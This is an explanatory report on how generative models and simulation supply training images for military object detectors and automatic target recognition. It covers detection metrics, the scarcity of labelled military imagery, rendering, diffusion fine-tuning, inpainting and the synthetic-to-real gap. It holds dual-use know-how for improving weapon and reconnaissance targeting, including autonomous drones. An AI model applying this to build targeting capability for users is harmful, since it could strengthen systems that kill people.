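# Synthetic imagery, simulation and military perception: what general-purpose generative models contribute

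## Military perception systems and their shortage of training images

A military perception system is software that uses sensor data to identify what is present and where. Armed forces want such software because drones, aircraft and satellites record far more imagery than their analysts can watch. The software learns from pictures in which a person has already marked every tank, truck or soldier. Marked pictures of cars and suitcases are plentiful, but those of howitzers are rare. Generative models, which produce new images, video or text after training on very large collections of existing ones, offer some ways around the shortage, although their makers built most of them for general rather than military use.

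Ukrainian forces use Vezha, the video module of their DELTA combat system, to detect equipment in video from reconnaissance drones. A computer stores each frame as a grid of numbers that represent coloured dots. A detector, the trained model at the centre of the system, takes in the grid and returns a list of detected objects. One entry might contain four numbers that fix the corners of a rectangle, the word "tank", and a confidence score of 0.87. Display software draws the rectangle and the word over the picture, which helps the operator notice objects they might miss when tired. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, puts the time for detecting one piece of equipment at 2.2 seconds. The operator still has to work out whether a detected tank is a wreck or a decoy.

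Most of the images come from three kinds of sensor. An ordinary camera records visible light and captures fine detail by day but very little at night. An infrared camera records heat, so a running engine or a human body stands out in the dark. A radar sends out radio waves and builds an image from the echoes, which works through cloud but looks little like a photograph. A detector built for one sensor cannot simply be used with another. Kayser and Pletsch note in *Increasing complexity* (2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that the training data have to be compatible with the sensors the system uses.

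Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* describes surveillance as persistent monitoring, reconnaissance as gathering information to answer a specific military question, and intelligence as what analysts produce from both. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides the work into tasking, collecting, processing, exploiting and disseminating. Perception software is used in processing and exploiting, where people or machines turn raw footage into usable information.

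Automatic target recognition (ATR) is a narrower term for the military use of detectors and classifiers to find and identify equipment or people. (A classifier names what an image shows without marking where it is.) According to Kayser and Pletsch, work on ATR goes back to the 1960s. In the 1980s engineers compared images with stored templates, such as the outline of a fighter jet. Since the 2010s they have relied increasingly on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, and this change made the supply of examples a bottleneck.

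Automatic target recognition (ATR) can draw a box around a possible target for an analyst, or it can steer a weapon. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026), describes both a drone that steers itself onto a target its operator has picked and an unmanned system that enters an assigned area, detects a target autonomously and acts on its mission logic. The second system is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement elsewhere that a human operator makes the final decision to engage. Detection errors also have more serious consequences in that system.

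### How a detector learns

Training starts with an annotator, who draws a rectangle around each object in an image and picks its class from a fixed list. A training program then runs the image through the model, compares its boxes and classes with the annotator's, and computes the loss, a number that grows with each wrong class and misplaced edge. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

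Teams usually take a detector already trained on a large civilian image collection and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples for the narrower task. The standard civilian collection is MS COCO. It holds 328,000 images with 2.5 million annotations, in classes such as car, apple and suitcase, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026).

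Researchers also hold some images back from training, because a detector tested on its training images could score well by memorising them. For *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 959 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle from the web. They used at most 360 for training, or 24 of each kind. They used another 150 as a validation set, to check during training which version of the model worked best, and tested the finished detector on the remaining 449.

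### Precision, recall and mAP50

To score a detector, an evaluator first has to decide when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the annotator drew a box 100 pixels wide and 30 high around a tank seen from the side, gun barrel included, and the detector's box takes in only the hull and turret, 60 pixels wide and 30 high. The shared area is 1,800 pixels and the total is 3,000, so the overlap is 0.6. The box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the detector gets no credit for a tank it found. Liezenga and colleagues saw detectors lose marks in this way, and doubted whether a missing barrel matters much to a soldier.

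Suppose a test set contains 10 vehicles and the detector returns 12 boxes, 8 of them correct. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector found, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other four boxes are false alarms, and the detector missed two vehicles. A duplicate box on a vehicle already found also counts as a false alarm.

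The two numbers pull against each other, because each box comes with a confidence score and the user chooses how high a score to demand. Suppose that the detector's wrong boxes are the fifth, seventh, tenth and eleventh when one ranks all 12 from most to least confident. The choice of cut-off then looks like this:

| Boxes shown to the operator | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 most confident | 4 | 100% | 40% |
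| 6 most confident | 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 9 most confident | 7 | 78% | 70% |
| all 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% |

Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. An evaluator goes down the ranked list, notes the precision at each correct box, adds these values and divides by the number of vehicles actually present. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.83 + 0.75 + 0.78 + 0.67) / 10, or about 0.70, usually reported as 70 out of 100. Benchmark programs smooth the precision values slightly first. The two vehicles the detector missed contribute nothing, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only 80. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each class, such as tanks or trucks, and takes the mean. The result is called mAP50 if a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct. A stricter measure, mAP50:95, averages the score over overlap thresholds from 0.5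 to 0.95, and so rewards boxes that fit tightly.

Published claims about fielded systems seldom give both precision and recall. The Ukrainian defence ministry reports that its detection system finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, which is a recall figure. Without the matching precision, readers cannot tell whether an operator sees one false alarm or fifty for every seven vehicles the system correctly detects.

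### What civilian training leaves out

The shortage of military images would hardly matter if civilian detectors worked well on military footage. Liezenga and colleagues tested this by running eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from STORE, a European defence project. The frames were filmed at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway, and show T-72 tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled howitzers among trees, rain and snow. Only project members have access to the footage, so no public model can have trained on it. The team made the task easy by requiring only that the detectors tell persons from vehicles.

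The best detector scored 29.3 at the 0.5 overlap threshold. For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on the stricter average. The team then fine-tuned the detectors on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. This raised one detector's score on air-to-ground footage from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on ground-level footage fell from 26.9 to 18.9. The detector evidently learned something about aerial views from the civilian images but lost some of its earlier ability. The researchers concluded that training on military images is "still crucial".

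The results warrant some caution because all the air-to-ground footage came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway, which makes the effects of viewpoint and landscape hard to separate. The team also left out the larger versions of one promising detector because training them took too much computing time. But fixing these problems alone would not close a gap this large.

### Why labelled military images are scarce

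Secrecy is the most obvious cause of the shortage. Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), quotes a Ukrainian drone developer warning that training footage can give away areas of operation, tactics and targeting. Owners of such footage therefore restrict access to it. Ukraine has by far the largest openly acknowledged collection, 5 million annotated battlefield frames, and lets outside developers train models on it inside a secure platform. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that developers cannot copy the data or take it out.

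Secrecy also makes it harder for an army to use its own recordings. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that the problem is often a lack of good labelled data rather than a lack of data. Deng cites a survey of the US Department of Defense in which only 13% of active-duty personnel and 32% of civilian staff thought their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Respondents also complained that data sat in separate departments and never reached the right analyst.

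Collecting these images is also expensive. The European Commission's *STORE* factsheet (2023) estimates the project's cost at €23.3 million over 36 months, for 20 companies and institutes. This includes work on recognition software, so the cost per image cannot be calculated from it, but it gives an idea of the expense of bringing together tanks, drones, crews and annotators. Some subjects cost even more to photograph. Landmines, according to *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026), require inert ordnance, a controlled site and extensive safety procedures, which makes large-scale labelling prohibitively expensive.

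Other equipment is hard to find and photograph, such as an adversary's newest vehicles. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, add that familiar equipment can become new to a detector when crews repaint it, upgrade it, change its camouflage or drive it into a different landscape. Images that were adequate for one mission may therefore be unrepresentative of the next.

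The hardest gap to fill is the set of conditions that nobody has photographed. Fifteen vehicles, eight viewing directions, three distances, four seasons, and day or night already make 2,880 combinations, before any smoke, mud or netting. Detectors perform worse in conditions missing from their training. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) describe how vehicle detectors from one region fail in another because the roads, vehicles, light and camera angle differ. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness when weather and terrain change, even in very large models with broad training. Deng notes that a drone flying high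 collects steep views from above, which may be nearly useless for training the detector of a drone that flies low.

Public collections of military images exist, but they offer limited detail and variety. KIIT-MiTA, a set of labelled drone photographs, has seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle (*Federated Learning for Object Detection*, 2026). A detector trained on it can identify a tank but not whose it is. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that the set does not reflect the variety of real conditions.

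### Three indirect routes

General-purpose models, which have broad training and many uses, can ease the shortage by generating training images. They can produce a picture of a vehicle in snow when no such photograph exists. They can often supply the label too, since a user who requests a picture of a howitzer already knows what it should show. A team then trains an ordinary detector on a mixture of real and artificial images.

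Simulated environments can do more than supply single pictures. A drone's steering software can fly thousands of simulated missions without losing an aircraft, and planning software can try out courses of action. Heslinga and colleagues, for instance, used simulation both to train vehicle detectors and to develop decision support for mission planning. Generative models can help build the simulated terrain, or even predict from one moment to the next what a camera would see.

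The remaining route requires little or no training of a special detector. Some general-purpose models can answer questions about an image in words. An analyst can give such a model a satellite photograph and ask what has changed at an airfield since last month.

In all three cases the general-purpose model supports perception, or the training of machines that perceive and act. Armed forces also use such models more directly, as chat assistants for staff work such as summarising reports, drafting orders and comparing plans. Kayser and Pletsch describe a 2023 demonstration by the software company Palantir in which a commander asks a chatbot which weapons are near a target, how long they would take to get there and what to do next. In that demonstration the commander interacts with the model itself, whereas an image generator may run on a laboratory computer months before the drone takes off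 and does not need to be on board.

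## Rendered, generated and edited images

Synthetic data are training or test data that come from a computer program instead of a sensor. Mantellassi (2024), in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, writes that such data reproduce some of the structure and statistics of real data. A collection can be fully synthetic, partially synthetic (artificial items replace a small part of a real collection) or hybrid (real and artificial items are blended). Teams that already have a few real photographs usually build hybrids.

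Flipping a photograph left to right or darkening it also produces a new image, but adds no object or scene that wasn't in the original. Researchers call this augmentation, and Hofmeijer and colleagues treat it separately from synthetic data.

The main methods of making synthetic images differ in where the object's shape, the scene and the label come from:

| Method | Object's shape | Scene | Label |
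|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | 3D model | 3D scene or panoramic photograph | Calculated from the geometry |
| Full generation | Generator's training images | Generator's training images | Class from the request, box from a second model or a person |
| Inpainting | Reference photograph or prompt | Real photograph | Class from the request, box from the area filled in |
| Editing | Real photograph | Real photograph, with new weather, light or surfaces | Copied from the photograph |
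| Sensor translation | Real photograph | Real photograph, redrawn as another sensor would record it | Copied from the photograph |

### Rendering from 3D models

To render an image, a program places a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and calculates the light that would reach a virtual camera. Fokkinga and colleagues describe how the TNO researchers did this with Blender, a free 3D program. The researchers surrounded each vehicle with a panoramic photograph and varied the viewpoint, distance, tilt, paint and fitted equipment. Because the program stores the position of every surface, it can calculate the vehicle's bounding box exactly. It can also calculate what share of the vehicle a bush hides, which a human annotator can only estimate.

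But simulators take a long time to develop, and each new setting needs an extension, according to *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data* (Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues, 2025), a review of the options for military use. The images also depend on the quality of the 3D models, which someone has to build or buy.

General-purpose models can take over some of this work. For the landmine study *Diffuse the object, keep its label*, researchers at the Belgian Royal Military Academy gave one photograph of a field to a commercial vision-language model, which accepts pictures and answers in text. The model wrote a program that built a crude 3D version of the field, with ground, plants, rocks and sticks. The mines still came from 3D models.

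### How a diffusion model generates an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality pictures. Training starts by spoiling real images with noise, according to this formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, with every pixel value scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The term ε is a grid of random numbers of the same size, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and xₜ is the noisy image after t steps. The number ᾱₜ sets the proportions of image and noise, and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, each pixel keeps half its original value and gains 0.87 times its random number, so a pixel of 0.6 with a random number of −1 becomes 0.3 − 0.87, or −0.57. Ho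 and colleagues used 1,000 steps, after which less than 1% of the original value remained.

In principle, the program adds noise to the image a little at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that training can skip the intermediate steps because many small doses of bell-curve noise add up to one dose of the same kind. The program therefore picks an image and a random step, then applies the formula once. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise, ε. The loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the noise actually added.

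To generate an image, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, adds a small amount of fresh noise and repeats. The final image is not in the training collection but statistically resembles the photographs there. Different starting noise gives a different image.

A prompt steers the process through a text encoder, which turns it into numbers that the network takes as an extra input at each step. The network can follow a prompt only if it was trained on captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used text-to-image model, learned from roughly two to five billion image-text pairs from the web. To reduce computation, it works on a compressed version of each picture, with 64 by 64 values instead of 512 by 512 pixels. FLUX.1 [dev], a newer model from Black Forest Labs, takes a more direct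 path from noise to image and needs fewer steps.

A generated image of a howitzer comes without a bounding box to show where the howitzer is. In their 2026 experiment, Fokkinga and colleagues used a second general-purpose model, Grounding DINO, to add the boxes. It locates objects described in words, so it needed no training on military vehicles. It only had to find a military vehicle of any kind, because the request for the image already specified the class. The researchers kept the box with the highest confidence score in each image and judged by eye that the boxes fitted well.

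Keeping one box per image is risky if the generator has added a second tank in the background, because that tank has no label and training will penalise the detector for finding it. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* reports a similar problem in a project on mushrooms, where a diffusion model occasionally added unlabelled mushrooms. The resulting detector favoured precision over recall.

### Fine-tuning and outlines

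A general image generator can produce a plausible armoured vehicle but not reliably a Boxer or a Fennek, so a team has to fine-tune it. Retraining all the parameters on a few photographs tends to make a model memorise them and lose earlier abilities. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, developed for language models, that trains far fewer parameters. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, W₀. The method freezes W₀ and trains a correction, BA, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 8,000. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged.

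The correction is also a small file. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues stored one in 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, and a hundred adapted versions could share the same base model. Fokkinga and colleagues trained one correction for each of their 15 vehicle classes, using 8 or 24 photographs captioned by a vision-language model. In an earlier review, they noted that one can combine corrections, such as one for a vehicle and one for a type of weather, although merging too many could worsen the results in their preliminary work.

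Words are a poor way to specify a viewpoint. One prompt in the 2026 experiment asked for a Boxer in front three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders, and the image followed neither instruction. Many other images also drifted to frontal or slightly angled views. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) had already introduced a way to give a generator a drawing as well as a prompt. The method, ControlNet, locks the original network and makes a trainable copy of part of it. The copy takes in the outline and feeds its output back into the locked network through connections that start at zero, so it does not disturb the image before training. Training then adjusts the copy to steer the image towards the given lines.

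Fokkinga and colleagues rendered 3D vehicles from many angles, extracted the edges and used FLUX to generate images that followed them. This let them control the viewpoint and reuse the exact bounding box from the 3D program. But the method needs 3D models again, and avoiding them had been the main appeal of generating images. The guide can instead come from a photograph, as the 2025 review showed with a depth map, which records how far away each point is. This gives the generated vehicle the pose of one in an existing photograph, but it can't provide angles that nobody has photographed.

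### Changing a real photograph

Inpainting fills in a marked area of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. The method suits armed forces because they have plenty of drone and satellite images of empty landscape but few of the relevant vehicles. Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, tried it on 1,000 frames of civilian drone video. They used a model called AnyDoor to replace a car in one frame with a bus, van or truck from another. The marked area around the car became the new vehicle's bounding box, and the other vehicles kept their human-annotated labels.

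AnyDoor was trained on videos that show the same object in different poses or light, so it can turn and relight a vehicle instead of just pasting it. It doesn't always preserve the vehicle's features, and it lost some when the TNO reviewers gave it a picture of a military vehicle without training it further. The inverse operation, outpainting, keeps a real vehicle and generates everything around it, which preserves the vehicle's details but makes the landscape artificial.

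Editing changes the appearance of a whole photograph and keeps its layout. A program can do this by adding a moderate amount of noise to a real photograph of a tank, rather than starting from pure noise, and then removing it under a prompt such as "heavy snow". The coarse layout survives, while the network repaints the fine detail. With too little noise, hardly any snow appears, and with too much, the tank may disappear. The original label remains correct only if the tank stays in the same place and still looks like the same vehicle.

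Sensor translation converts an image from one sensor type to another, such as an ordinary photograph into an imitation infrared image. Some translators learn from pairs of pictures that show the same view through both sensors. Such pairs are rare, so other translators learn from two unmatched collections by converting an image to the other type and back, and training penalises any difference from the original. With either method, the shape and label carry over but the heat does not, because an ordinary photograph doesn't record whether a vehicle's engine was running ten minutes earlier.

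### Where the information comes from

If a team fine-tunes a generator on eight photographs of a vehicle, generates 150 more and trains a detector on all of them, it is fair to ask what the 150 can add. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, approached this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. No amount of processing can make a set of data more informative about the world than it was to begin with. For the vehicle one can write it as

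I(V; G) ≤ I(V; D)

where V is the vehicle's true appearance, G the generated images, D everything that went into them, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Geng and colleagues compared generated and real images as training data for recognition models. They used Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a public collection of two billion captioned web images, to generate pictures for a recognition task, and searched the same collection for real pictures of the same things. They then trained one model on each set. Across five tasks, the real pictures always did as well or better. The task closest to military recognition was telling aircraft types apart. A general model scored 64.9% on it before this training, 68.7% after training on about 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after training on the same number of real ones. The generated images did worse partly because of blur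 and similar flaws, and partly because they distorted details that distinguish one class from another.

The result still leaves a military team reasons to use generated images. The theorem limits information but doesn't cover how well a detector can use it, and a generator can arrange what it has learned into scenes that the detector needs. A team may also have no access to the collection its generator was trained on, and Geng and colleagues accept that generated images remain useful in that case. Besides the eight photographs, D includes the web collection, with its millions of pictures of fog, low sun, mud, birch forests and wet roads. A detector trained on eight parade photographs lacks much of that, and a generated image can supply it.

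The web pictures contribute much less about the vehicle itself. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation (2025)* describes a similar problem in biology, where a general image generator working from written descriptions of specialised categories produced pictures far from the real ones. Snel and colleagues met a related limit because their frames contained only 44 different buses. Inpainting improved bus detection until the team had added ten times the original number, but at twenty times the benefit was gone. The added copies showed the same few buses in more places and introduced no new ones.

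A user can add information that may appear in none of the photographs, for example by specifying eight wheels, provided the generator follows the prompt. A 3D model adds far more because it fixes the object's shape from every side. This probably explains why rendered images helped the TNO detector more than generated ones when the team added each to the same real photographs, and why using both helped most. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that the renders contributed geometry and viewpoints, while the generator added variety in appearance.

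### A new vehicle and three photographs

Suppose an army fields a new armoured vehicle and an analyst has three photographs of it, all from a parade on a sunny day. Two show the front and one shows the left side. The analyst fine-tunes a general-purpose generator on them and asks for a thousand images.

Many of the generated images could be useful. The generator can show the front of the vehicle in snow, at dusk, behind a hedge or under dust, because its training images included many examples of these conditions. But none of the photographs shows the rear or the roof, and a drone overhead sees mostly the roof. If the analyst asks for these views, the generator will still produce them in sharp detail, with hatches and vents that resemble those of other armoured vehicles. These details may be right if the vehicle's designers followed common practice, but the analyst cannot tell from the images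 whether they are. The detector trains on the invented roof in the same way as on the real headlights.

The TNO experiment is an easier test than this. Its smallest set had eight photographs per class, and the classes included the Leopard and the Abrams, which people have photographed for decades. Its test pictures also came from the web, and Fokkinga and colleagues suspect that they happened to match the close, frontal views the generator tends to produce.

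The Belgian landmine study is closer to the hard case, because mines are rare or absent in the images used to train generators. The researchers rendered mines among 3D plants, then used a diffusion model to repaint the scene to look like the real field. When the model could repaint everything, it turned parts of the mines into plant-like shapes, and some bounding boxes no longer contained a mine. Pasting the rendered mines back on top kept the labels valid but left the mines looking like computer graphics. In the best setting, the diffusion model contributed a tenth of the mine's appearance.

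That small allowance roughly doubled recall for the PMA-2, a plain disc with little contrast, but made no difference for the PFM-1, which has a distinctive butterfly outline. The researchers speculate that a detector can find a PFM-1 by its outline alone but needs surface detail to find a PMA-2. If so, the generator helped with light and texture, and the shape had to come from the 3D models.

The analyst with three photographs therefore needs another source for the missing sides. A 3D model could supply them, but its builder would have to work out the roof from the same photographs, unless there is a technical drawing or a known older vehicle on the same chassis. The safer choice is to generate only the views that the photographs support and accept that the detector will be weak from behind. It might still locate the vehicle and label it as some kind of armoured vehicle. In the TNO experiment,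 localisation was already good, and the synthetic images mainly improved the naming. A wrong hatch also does the most harm to naming.

### General-purpose models and open weights

Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 [dev] count as general-purpose models because their developers had no military purpose in designing them, and later military use doesn't change that. The team in The Hague used the method of Hu and colleagues, which left FLUX's parameters unchanged, and trained small additional files for the Boxer, the Fennek and the other vehicles. Those files contain everything the system learned from military photographs.

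Adding such files requires access to the inside of the network, as does using ControlNet, which copies some of the network's layers. Open weights, parameters that anyone can download, run and fine-tune, are therefore very important here. The 2025 review by Fokkinga and colleagues attributes the wide adoption of an early Stable Diffusion version, and the growth of tools for adapting it, to its open release. Several methods for teaching such models a new subject or style appeared within six months of the first release. The review considers Midjourney, a closed commercial generator, less suitable for military data because users cannot fine-tune it directly.

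A closed model can still generate useful training images of bad weather. The review describes a self-driving car project in which researchers generated such images with Midjourney and improved a car detector by training on them. Cars are common on the web, so the researchers did not need to teach the generator a new object. For an unfamiliar vehicle, the user depends on whatever the provider allows, perhaps a reference picture alongside the prompt, and has to send the photographs to the provider's computers. An army that considers its photographs secret may not want to do that. With open weights, it can fine-tune the model on a machine with no outside connection, though the licence may restrict what the model is used for.

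## The gap between synthetic and real images

A detector trained on synthetic images usually does worse on real photographs than one trained on real photographs. Researchers call the difference the synthetic-to-real gap. To measure it, a team trains the same detector twice, once on each kind of image, and scores both versions on the same real test set:

gap = S(real → real) − S(synthetic → real)

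S is a score such as mAP50, and the arrow runs from the training images to the test images.

*RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) was an early and influential study that measured the gap for detecting aircraft in satellite images. Its real dataset held 253 satellite scenes from 22 countries, with about 14,700 aircraft labelled by hand. Its synthetic dataset held 50,000 images from a game engine, with about 630,000 aircraft parked at 15 simulated airports. On real test scenes, a detector trained on the real images reached an mAP50 of 96.8, compared with 87.0 for one trained on the synthetic images. When the detector also had to sort civil transport aircraft into small, medium and large, the scores were 92.2 and 59.1, so the gap grew from 9.8 points to 33.

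The size of the gap also depends on how many real images the comparison detector was trained on, so a published gap is hard to interpret without knowing what the real training set contained. In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on 12,000 rendered images of 15 military vehicles and tested it on 449 web photographs. It scored 41.1. A detector trained on 24 real photographs of each vehicle scored 86.8, but one trained on only two of each scored 38.3, lower than the detector trained on rendered images.

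Some studies use the same name for a different quantity, S(synthetic → synthetic) − S(synthetic → real), which measures how much a developer will overrate the detector by testing only on synthetic images.

### Ordinary domain shift and the Air Force program

Ordinary domain shift is a change of place, season or camera between real training images and real test images. The synthetic-to-real gap needs to be measured differently, although Hofmeijer and colleagues treat it as a special case of domain shift. A detector trained on real Dutch photographs and tested in Finland faces domain shift but no synthetic-to-real gap.

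In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental target recognition software, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied that it was right 90% of the time.

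The article describes only a change of sensor, angle and number of missiles, though people sometimes cite the case as a warning about synthetic data. It mentions synthetic images as a possible way to supply missing views. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, Simpson's account doesn't show which one hurt performance.

A detector's confidence scores matter as much as its accuracy. If wrong boxes score as high as right ones, no cut-off will separate them. Training on synthetic images can cause this fault, because the detector's confidence scores reflect how well it did on those images.

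### Where the differences come from

Some of the gap comes from texture. Images contain coarse patterns, such as a dark hull against a pale field, and fine ones, such as gravel, rust or sensor grain. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe research that found less variation in the fine patterns of synthetic images than in those of real ones, probably because synthetic surfaces are simpler. A detector trained only on tidy scenes can then make mistakes on real clutter. In *RarePlanes*, the detector trained on synthetic images still found most of the aircraft, but it also labelled snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft, so its precision suffered more than its recall.

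The viewpoint and distance chosen for the virtual camera may also not match the mission. The TNO researchers placed theirs 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle. That range suits a soldier at a roadside, but the same tank covers a few dozen pixels in an image taken by a drone several hundred metres up.

Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the background. If every vehicle in a rendered collection stands near the middle of the image, with a crisp outline against a slightly soft panorama, the detector can reduce its training loss by learning to box anything crisp in the middle. This works on every synthetic image but fails on real ones, where a hedge is as sharp as a tank. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) attributes such background bias to synthetic samples with too little diversity.

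A simulated object may have the wrong shape. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) investigated why their detector named some vehicles correctly up to 85% of the time and others never. The results closely tracked the level of detail in the 3D models. The model of the T-90 tank had 12,261 polygons, the flat facets that make up its surface, while that of the M109 howitzer had 625. The researchers then simplified all 15 models to about 1,000 polygons and trained again, six times for each setting. One detector's mAP50 fell from 44.0 to 40.1 with light simplification and to 37.8 with heavy simplification.

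When Eker and colleagues simplified only the detailed models, accuracy rose for some vehicles whose crude models they hadn't touched. The original detector gave the names of vehicles with detailed models too freely, and the most likely reason for the improvement is that those names then competed less with the others. A team with a detailed model of one tank and a crude model of another may therefore bias its detector towards the first. Eker and colleagues recommend improving the crude models instead of simplifying the detailed ones, which makes sense but which they did not test. They also suspect that polygon count is partly a stand-in for other qualities, such as the accuracy of the paintwork.

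### Varying the synthetic scenes

The best-known remedy is domain randomisation. A team varies the lighting, background, camera position, paint and pose in its synthetic scenes widely, sometimes beyond what is realistic, in the hope that real conditions fall within the range.

Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of simulation variety*, tested how much each kind of variety contributes. They started with four easily distinguished vehicles, each shown in 800 images against 100 backgrounds, from all sides and in several paint schemes and versions. They then reduced one kind of variety at a time, for example by using four backgrounds or a single paint scheme, and trained a new detector. Heslinga and colleagues report in their overview that every reduction lowered the score on real photographs. On the harder task with 15 vehicles, reducing nearly every kind of variety lowered mAP50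 from 41.1 to 28.1 with the same number of images.

Variety alone can be enough when the task is easy. The four-vehicle detector, trained without any real military images, reached an mAP50 of 95 on real photographs. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) also reports successful transfer from randomised synthetic scenes to several real collections, but its detector only has to find drones. The same rendering method fell far short for the 15-vehicle detector, which has to tell a Leopard from an Abrams.

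Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more variety helped more than more realism. This can be reconciled with the finding about polygons if the surroundings and the object play different roles. The detector has to recognise the vehicle and ignore its surroundings, so the vehicle's shape should be right and the surroundings should vary as much as possible.

Randomisation fails when real images differ from synthetic ones in an important way that nobody thought to vary. A team that had randomised weather, paint and terrain for the Air Force's missiles, but kept the slanting view, would have been just as unprepared for the near-vertical sensor. Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that some real variation is inherently unpredictable, in which case the gap may never close completely. Some kinds of variety also take more work to add than others. Turning a 3D model takes one line of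 code, while a new camouflage net may take an artist days.

### Aligning features

Alignment is meant to make the detector respond to synthetic and real images in the same way. Each layer of a detector turns the image into a new set of numbers, called features, and the last layers derive the boxes and classes from them. In the classic method, a second, small network is trained to predict from these features whether the image was synthetic or real. The main network is trained both to detect vehicles correctly and to make the small network's predictions wrong. If this succeeds, the features no longer carry any obvious sign of where the image came from.

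Feature alignment works less well for detection than for classifying whole images. A vehicle often covers only a small part of the picture, so the network can meet the alignment goal mostly by matching the sky and grass. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that one attempt brought only limited gains for this reason, and that later methods align the features of each candidate object separately. Even when features match well overall, the network can mislabel objects. If boxy features go with trucks in the synthetic images and with armoured carriers in the real ones, it can still label the carriers as trucks.

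A different approach leaves the detector unchanged and uses a diffusion model to redraw each incoming real image in the style of the training images before passing it to the detector. Other researchers have objected that the redrawn images may form a third kind, neither real nor quite like the training set, and have proposed also training the detector on synthetic images of that kind. Another concern for weapons and reconnaissance drones is that the generative model may alter the object the detector is meant to find.

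Aligning the features of synthetic and real images may not be necessary. Heslinga and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the features inside one of their best vehicle detectors, trained on rendered images and 24 real photographs per class. Real and synthetic images formed clearly separate clusters, yet the detector did well on real photographs. Such maps distort distances, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a detector can handle both kinds of image while representing them differently.

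### Adding a few real photographs

The most dependable remedy is to mix some real images into the training set. In the experiment with 15 vehicles, the researchers filled each training batch half with real and half with rendered images, repeating the few real ones as often as necessary. These are the mAP50 scores on real test photographs for one of their two detectors:

| Real photographs per vehicle | Real only | With rendered images of low variety | With rendered images of full variety |
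|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 54.1 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| 24 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 |

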